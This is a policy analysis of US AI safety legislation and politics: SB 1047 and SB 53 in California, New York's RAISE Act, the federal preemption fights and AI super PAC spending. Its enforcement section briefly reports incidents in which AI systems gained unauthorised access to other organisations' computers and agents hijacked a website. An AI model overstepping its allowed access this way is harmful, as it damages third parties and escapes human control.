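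In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and said rules should be based on empirical evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

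Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill for doing too little and for doing too much. He added that he would have welcomed these comments "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". If Newsom's office had not shared its objections before the veto, the coalition had persuaded the legislature to pass the bill without knowing what the governor wanted.

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's money for the veto. Astral Codex Ten points to the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This evidence is circumstantial, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them and nobody has shown that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favour.

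### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

After the veto, the technology policy writer Dean Ball urged AI safety advocates to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower at first. As of April 2025, it would only have protected whistleblowers and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) recorded no opposition submitted in time for its hearing. The Senate voted 37–0 for this version in May, so the vote isn't evidence of unanimous support for the law that Newsom signed.

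In June, an expert working group that Newsom had set up after the veto published its report on frontier AI. Three weeks later, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, announcing them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An Assembly committee then added a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030.

Most of the cuts came in amendments on 5 September, about a week before the Assembly's vote. The committee says the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. The earlier terms below come mainly from the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

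| Provision | Before the cuts | In the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
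| Loss of control that companies must report | If it causes death, injury or property damage | If it causes death or injury |
| Power to change which companies the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The change to whistleblower protections has drawn particular criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the late amendments left few people eligible. The San Francisco Public Press, which published his article, reports that Wiener accepted the amendments while bargaining with industry, and that they excluded thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners. They also removed protection for outside testers, whom companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour.

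The final bill also stops cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier AI. The sponsors gave up little, since few cities were likely to regulate OpenAI, but they accepted state preemption of local rules while the federal government was trying to override state laws.

One change instead extended the bill's duties to slightly smaller disasters, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

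### What each partner brought

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was SB 1047's link to technical researchers. The blog Astral Codex Ten guesses that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the fund's sister organisation, supplied expertise and helped win Musk's endorsement. The Secure AI Project replaced the fund as the third sponsor for SB 53. It wrote the main supporting letter, which matches each recommendation in the governor's working group report to part of the bill.

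Encode brought in people who wouldn't normally lobby on frontier AI, including more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA in 2024. Ball complained that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He was probably right about their motives, but their involvement hadn't yet shifted the bill's text away from catastrophes.

For SB 53, Encode (2025) organised a letter to Newsom from 23 groups that mostly work on child safety, youth or privacy. They argued that politicians had failed to foresee the harm from social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. They suggested that if a law like SB 53 had existed then, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen of Facebook could have come forward years earlier. The letter doesn't mention extinction, so a parents' group could sign it because of its experience with Instagram, without taking a view on superintelligence.

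Several passages in Encode's letter are nearly identical to the Secure AI Project's. Both letters state that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General, which was no longer true after the September amendments. The mistake is good evidence that the groups shared drafting, and suggests that the child-safety groups contributed their reputations more than their own analysis of the bill.

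Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, contributed CalCompute to the bill. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) describes CalCompute as a public alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which dominate the computing power that AI developers need. The deal let a progressive group tell its allies that the bill would spread the benefits of AI as well as limit its dangers. The safety groups gave up little, because CalCompute didn't weaken any safety duty, although those who want to slow AI down might not welcome more computing power for AI development.

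The source of the legislative contacts is harder to identify. Wiener was the most valuable contact, and he was interested before the coalition existed. By 2025, Encode and Economic Security California Action had worked with him on a bill that passed both chambers, so they didn't have to build relationships with legislators from scratch.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The legislature passed both bills comfortably, so any explanation for the different outcomes has to explain why Newsom changed his mind.

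A broader coalition is the least convincing explanation, because SB 1047's coalition was at least as broad. The labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU and the ironworkers supported both bills. SAG-AFTRA and the food workers' union UFCW supported SB 1047 but don't appear on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53's supporters. Three of that list's 56 entries are Encode under slightly different names. The new coalition did have more child-safety groups, and research on lobbying suggests that varied allies help most on contested issues. This explanation would be stronger if one of Newsom's aides said that a group new to the campaign had persuaded the governor, but none has said so publicly.

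There is better evidence that SB 53 became law because it was weaker than SB 1047. Some opponents softened their position as Wiener cut the bill. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thanked him for "meaningful improvements" and said they would oppose the bill only if he refused further changes, such as giving companies 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Other trade groups still opposed it outright. When Newsom signed the bill, he said it balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive.

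A second veto supports this explanation. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots because he thought it went too far, even though Common Sense Media and other respected child-safety groups had campaigned hard for it.

The main difficulty in explaining why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 is that he complained SB 1047 covered too few models, yet SB 53's main duties apply to even fewer companies. He either changed his mind or never considered the complaint decisive. Messages between his office and Wiener about the September amendments would be the best evidence of his reasons. If his staff asked for the cuts as a condition of his signature, the weaker bill would explain most of his decision to sign.

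Anthropic's support probably helped SB 53 pass, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the cuts to the bill. Anthropic must have written its letter of support after the cuts, because it mentions the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which were added to the bill on 5 September. In the letter, Anthropic contrasts SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Anthropic had also given SB 1047 qualified support, but the governor still vetoed it.

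The other companies' lack of registered opposition may have mattered more. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047 under their own names, but none of them is among SB 53's registered opponents, who are mostly trade associations. That gave a governor worried about driving AI companies out of California less reason to fear SB 53.

The working group gave Newsom a way to sign SB 53 without appearing to back down. One of its three leaders, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had published an article attacking SB 1047, and Pelosi had cited her when opposing the bill. Once Li had helped write a report in favour of more transparency, opponents couldn't easily claim that experts rejected the idea. The report did not endorse any bill, but the sponsors presented SB 53 as putting the advice of the governor's own working group into law.

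But SB 53 departed from that advice in two important ways. The working group had stressed independent evaluation, and the amendments removed the audits. It had also warned against using company size to decide which companies to regulate, because small firms can build risky models, and the final bill relied on a revenue threshold. So the report seems to have helped the bill more by making regulation respectable than by shaping its contents. If notes showed that Newsom's staff had checked the bill against the report, that would be evidence against this reading.

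National politics had changed as well. In his SB 1047 veto message, Newsom pointed to safety guidance that a federal institute was preparing, and said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. A year later, Donald Trump was president and the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Signing SB 53 let a Democratic governor oppose him with little political risk. This could explain why Newsom wanted to sign some AI law in 2025, but he was still willing to reject AI bills, as he did when he vetoed the one on chatbots.

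The weaker bill and the working group probably mattered most. They reinforced each other, because the group's report recommended the kind of transparency law that companies found easiest to accept. The coalition still contributed, since Newsom would not have vetoed a bill and then set up a working group without SB 1047. But its second success depended on accepting a bill that a reluctant governor could sign.

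### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a stronger bill, came under the same pressure. The state legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It protected contractors who reported problems and gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. In September, Winshell (2025) contrasted California's late concessions with New York's tougher bill in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

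Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker version of the bill before signing it in December. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, close to California's, but the 72-hour deadline remained. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The organisations and companies that backed SB 315 are unconfirmed, so it isn't yet evidence of what kind of coalition such a law needs.

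*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring both states' laws. If that is right, the Sacramento coalition influenced states where its members had to do much less work. Wiener has said that SB 53 would also make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But a model law can also limit later laws. Once California had settled for a maximum penalty of $1 million, New York's governor could cite that figure when companies complained about a $10 million maximum.

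### California's auditing laws

In September 2026, California returned to the audits it had removed from SB 53. Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that had added the audits to SB 53. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," she said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

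Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work:

- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could bias them, and must keep their records for ten years.
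- SB 813 lets the state give some auditors a higher, voluntary status as "independent verification organizations".

Some companies may choose to have an audit because it could help them defend against lawsuits over harm from their AI. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could check. These ideas go further than SB 53 but are not yet law.

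OpenAI supported both bills and also asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the association feared a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

### Has company support become the price of passage?

At least one leading AI company publicly supported SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the two auditing laws. No frontier AI law is known to have passed in any of these states while all the leading companies opposed it. But SB 1047 failed despite some company support, so a company's endorsement isn't enough to pass a bill.

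Legislators don't need the whole industry's consent to pass a law. Trade associations opposed SB 53, and at least one opposed the auditing laws. It may be enough for one prominent developer to say it can accept a bill, because this undermines the argument that regulation would ruin the industry.

Companies may endorse bills they expect to pass anyway, to look responsible or to gain influence over the details, so their support for a successful bill does not show that they decided the outcome. Anthropic wrote in its letter that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and many competitors already followed, and that without the bill, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The bill would therefore require little change from Anthropic and could protect it from less careful rivals.

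The endorsements are not evidence that companies would accept a law that forced them to stop building more powerful models. Every law that passed lets them continue, so there is no example yet of a company supporting the kind of limit that groups such as PauseAI want. A bill that could delay a profitable release would be a stronger test. If a state passed one despite opposition from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, company support would clearly not be necessary.

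### Enforcement so far

California is not known to have fined or sued any company under SB 53. The first alleged violation was reported in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the law, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, so the group could do little beyond making its accusation public.

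The attack on Hugging Face that summer exposed a larger gap in the law. According to Pho, the state said the incident didn't meet the threshold for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also didn't cover incidents in which AI systems from Anthropic and Meta gained access to other organisations' computers, or one in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

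The July 2025 version of SB 53 might have covered the Hugging Face attack. It required companies to report a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating the break-in and making repairs. Lawyers could have argued over whether that counted as damage. Legislators later removed property damage from this part of the bill, so OpenAI wouldn't need to dispute the point.

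Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Ziosi agrees that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, contributed to that report and has since joined Anthropic, so even people close to both the law and the industry accept that the law needs improvement.

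From 1 January 2027, state officials must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents and whistleblower complaints they review. If the first summaries contain almost nothing after a year like 2026, the sponsors will have a strong case for restoring some of what they gave up.

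## Blocking federal preemption and facing industry money

Federal preemption would stop states from enforcing California's SB 53 and similar laws. The Trump administration and members of Congress have tried several ways to impose it since May 2025, but none had produced a statute by December 2026. Groups that campaign on AI existential risk (AI-risk groups) helped to resist these attempts, but their allies had most of the political influence.

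### Why blocking is easier than passing

A bill becomes federal law only if the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber overrides his veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller majority can't end debate. Opponents can therefore block a bill by winning at any one stage. If the House, the Senate and the president each had an even chance of approving a bill, and decided independently, one bill in eight would pass.

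These rules help states resist preemption but also help companies resist a federal safety law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that access to lawmakers can be enough to block a bill or extract concessions. After the November 2026 elections, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the industry-funded group Leading the Future, reminded opponents that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

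Supporters of preemption have tried to get around the Senate's 60-vote rule through a budget procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, and through an executive order, which needs no vote.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025, the House passed, by a single vote, a budget reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, because such bills may deal only with budget matters.

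The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, as did 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media objected, and so did the Teamsters union and Steve Bannon, a populist conservative and former adviser to Trump. AI-risk groups in the opposition included Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

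Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was central to the moratorium's defeat. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions, but withdrew her support a day later, saying it could let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

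The idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he had lost, and several other senators who voted to remove it went on to support other forms of preemption.

Blackburn's explanation didn't mention extinction or loss of control. The attorneys general would probably have written to Congress even if no AI-risk group had existed, since the moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing their states' laws. The AI-risk groups supplied staff who followed the bill closely and could explain it to other organisations, which may have helped the alliance form quickly. Only Blackburn or her aides could show that these groups were decisive, for instance by describing a briefing that changed her mind between the two days.

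### A defence bill and an executive order

Republicans revived federal preemption within months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating preemption language. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard.

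Much of the first alliance reassembled. This time 36 attorneys general signed a letter, Republican governors including Ron DeSantis of Florida objected again, and child-safety and AI-risk groups lobbied against the clause. House leaders left it out of the defence bill in December. Because Republican governors and several Republican members of Congress opposed the clause, including it risked delaying a bill its supporters needed for other reasons. AI-risk groups again helped, but the disagreement within the president's party gave them an opportunity to influence the outcome.

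The administration then acted alone. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funds. An order like this can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has argued, but it can make the law more expensive to keep.

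The order also directed officials to draft legislation for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or governments' own use of AI. It did not exempt laws about catastrophic risk. The exemptions suggest that the White House was trying to satisfy the allies who had hurt it most in July. If child-safety groups and governors get what they want and stop opposing preemption, AI-risk groups will have far fewer partners in defending laws like SB 53.

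### Preemption in 2026

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November–December 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | Left out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A proposal to Congress |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Published for comment |
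| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | A new version in preparation |

In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as invalid wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

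Pressure sometimes worked without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it, and EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's governor had wanted changes since signing the original in 2024, so the lawsuits may only have sped them up. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop a bill requiring companies to publish safety protocols. He withdrew it, then criticised AI money in his state Senate campaign and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

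The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, is a more serious attempt because it offers federal rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that one safety group thought their June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 53. States couldn't place new obligations on those developers for openness about risks, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

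Those three areas contain most of what AI-risk groups have sought from states, while the exemptions cover what many of their allies care about, so the allies may accept the trade. On 22 November, the National Governors Association urged Congress to let states protect consumers, workers and children while the federal government oversees national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia would also leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, but told a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

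AI-risk groups could reasonably accept preemption if the federal law were strong, since they care more about how companies behave than about which government sets the rules. They worry that Congress will pass weak rules and stop states from adding to them.

Trahan proposed a way around this on 19 November called "floor preemption", under which the federal law sets a minimum. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could require reports within three days but couldn't allow 30. Obernolte has not agreed to the change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without him and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

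The industry's case for preemption deserves consideration. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data needed to do so. Small firms struggle most with such conflicts. CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing, because it depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The argument about small firms also barely applies to frontier safety laws, which cover only a few very large developers.

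A federal floor would leave companies facing different rules in different states, so the industry may prefer no federal law. It has a fair chance of getting that. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

### Lobbying and subpoenas

Companies were already expanding their lobbying before the preemption fight. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. These totals exclude election spending and are weak evidence of how much a company influenced any one bill.

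OpenAI also used legal demands. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered its subpoena for documents to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Calvin said OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was sponsoring.

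At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, NBC News reported that October. They included FLI and the Midas Project. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had joined the case by filing its brief, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding the company's critics. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. Questions about Musk's money were relevant to the lawsuit, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed messages about a California bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the demands didn't "seem great".

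The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month. But Encode was then a policy group of about three people, and answering a subpoena takes legal time that a group this size can hardly spare. Other small groups could avoid the expense by criticising someone else. Such choices leave few traces, so it is hard to tell whether the subpoenas had this effect.

### Leading the Future

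The industry's largest new means of political influence was Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 to push for light regulation and one national law overriding state laws. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

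Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised over $140 million. Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave a total of over $75 million, based on federal filings. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money not in those filings. HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) explains that the network also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

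Leading the Future copied the strategy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that tried to make politicians afraid of opposing the industry. This strategy doesn't require voters to agree with the industry, or even know what it wants. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a $372,000 advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, which praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won his nomination. Other politicians could still use campaign finance filings to find out who had paid for it.

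### Public First and Anthropic

Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The Israeli news site ynet, relaying Politico, traces this counter-movement to the failed moratorium. Its article *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) describes it as a mix of technology policy veterans, consumer advocates, opponents of monopolies and AI engineers who had grown rich from technology they feared.

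Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, saying that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Its gifts eventually reached $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PACs. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because a group that receives money for issue campaigns can spend more of its other donations on elections.

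The networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, both support some safeguards, including protection for children online, and they differ most over preemption. Neither campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence.

### How their candidates fared

The networks spent the most on June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and campaigned on AI safety. Calvin told Axios that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, which suggested that even it wasn't claiming credit.

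The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Both networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge.

| Network | Spending, by its own or press count | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
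|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which republished a Bloomberg article. Gage gives lower totals from federal records: $27.9 million for super PACs favouring the industry and $44.4 million for those favouring stricter rules. The networks' own figures may include spending on state elections and overheads that the federal records leave out.

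Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly supported candidates in safe seats, which can inflate a super PAC's record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered.

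The amounts for each race below come mainly from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

| General election | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham, Republican | Annie Andrews, Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, Republican | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
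| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary | Don Davis, Democrat |
| Florida, 25th district | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, in his primary | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat |

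Democrats won all five races, regardless of which network had supported the loser. Public First also backed Moskowitz's Republican opponent in Florida. The Democrats it supported generally won and the Republicans mostly lost, with exceptions such as Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska. The candidates' party explains these results much better than AI-related spending does.

### Did AI decide any votes?

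Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and voters had many other reasons to support them. Kelley's *Weekly Grounding #163* quotes exit polls in which 63% of voters disapproved of Trump's performance and 74% called the war in Iran a crucial or major factor in their vote.

NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which the subject ranked only 19th among issues. Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can rank only one first. The NBC result also can't show how many people voted out of concern about extinction, because the question combined AI with data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

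Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to punish politicians close to the industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. A fairer test would compare each target's share of the vote with that of similar Republicans the groups did not target. If the targets did several points worse, that would suggest the money had an effect, though the groups may have picked candidates who were already likely to do badly.

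Funding a winning candidate doesn't guarantee their support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

The election did bring legislators who wrote state AI laws into Congress, including Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI safety caucus. The new legislators understand the subject and can now help write federal bills, but Rutinel and Wiener supported regulation long before Public First spent money on them. The network helped them win, though they might have won anyway in a year when Democrats did so well.

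Legislators' fear of the industry's money may have declined more clearly. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of AI spending. Leading the Future still has over $20 million and says it is planning for 2028, so legislators in marginal seats can't ignore it yet.

### Who pays for AI-risk advocacy

AI-risk groups depend on a small number of wealthy donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found FLI and has funded many other groups. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI tokens of another cryptocurrency, valued at about $665 million.

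Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. His estimate covers technical research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't measure the foundation's share of funding for lobbying or protest. FLI has more influence on the protest groups, since it is PauseAI's biggest single funder.

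A donor can shape a field simply by choosing which groups to fund. Todd noted that the foundation had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks. This left AI safety with fewer conservative experts when Republicans controlled Congress and were deciding whether to preempt state laws.

A legislator could adjust for shared funding with a formula that economists use to measure market concentration. Suppose ten groups sign a letter, six share a main funder, and the other four each have their own. Squaring each funder's share of the signatures and adding the results gives 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4. Dividing one by this total gives 2.5, so the letter would count as 2.5 independent voices instead of ten. That is too low if the six groups reached their views separately, but ten is too high if those six exist only because of their shared funder.

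The alliance against preemption passes such a test far more easily than a letter from AI-risk groups alone. Attorneys general answer to voters or governors, unions get most of their money from members' dues, and neither depends on Moskovitz or FLI. A politician who distrusts Encode's donors can find the same demand in a letter from a Republican governor.

Secrecy about donors makes the problem worse on both sides. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, although Anthropic announced its gifts and Carson has said that employees of several rival AI companies contribute. The public therefore can't tell how much of the group's money comes from people who own shares in a company that new rules would affect.

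### The charge of manufactured alarm

Critics accuse these donors of creating the public alarm that the groups they fund then cite. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding an organisation called Horizon, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of PauseAI and Stop AI, has traced much of the field's money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible.

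The strong evidence of concentrated funding supports the claim that donors built the organisations, and probably that they brought the subject to Congress's attention earlier than would otherwise have happened. It doesn't establish that donors made the public afraid. In 2023, before most of these groups had any staff, most American voters were already telling pollsters that AI could threaten humanity. The later rise in opposition to data centres was about buildings people could see near their homes.

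Money may still have amplified those worries. According to ynet, no Democratic campaign advertisement between 2020 and 2024 mentioned data centres, but 659 did in the 2026 elections. Ynet concludes that the safety campaign succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about jobs, children and data centres. If so, the networks mainly exploited public anger that already existed.

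### The charge of regulatory capture

A second charge is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to control an industry end up serving companies within it, for example by keeping out competitors. In 2023, Andreessen applied an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to AI. Bans on Sunday alcohol sales had support from both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who made money selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and the large AI companies are the bootleggers.

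In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state laws. *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) reports that he was still warning about capture by the leading AI companies after the midterms.

There is some evidence for this. Sam Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models, which would have suited a company that could afford to comply. Anthropic supported SB 53, which required little that it wasn't already doing, and then funded advocacy for similar rules. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the philanthropists, also invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

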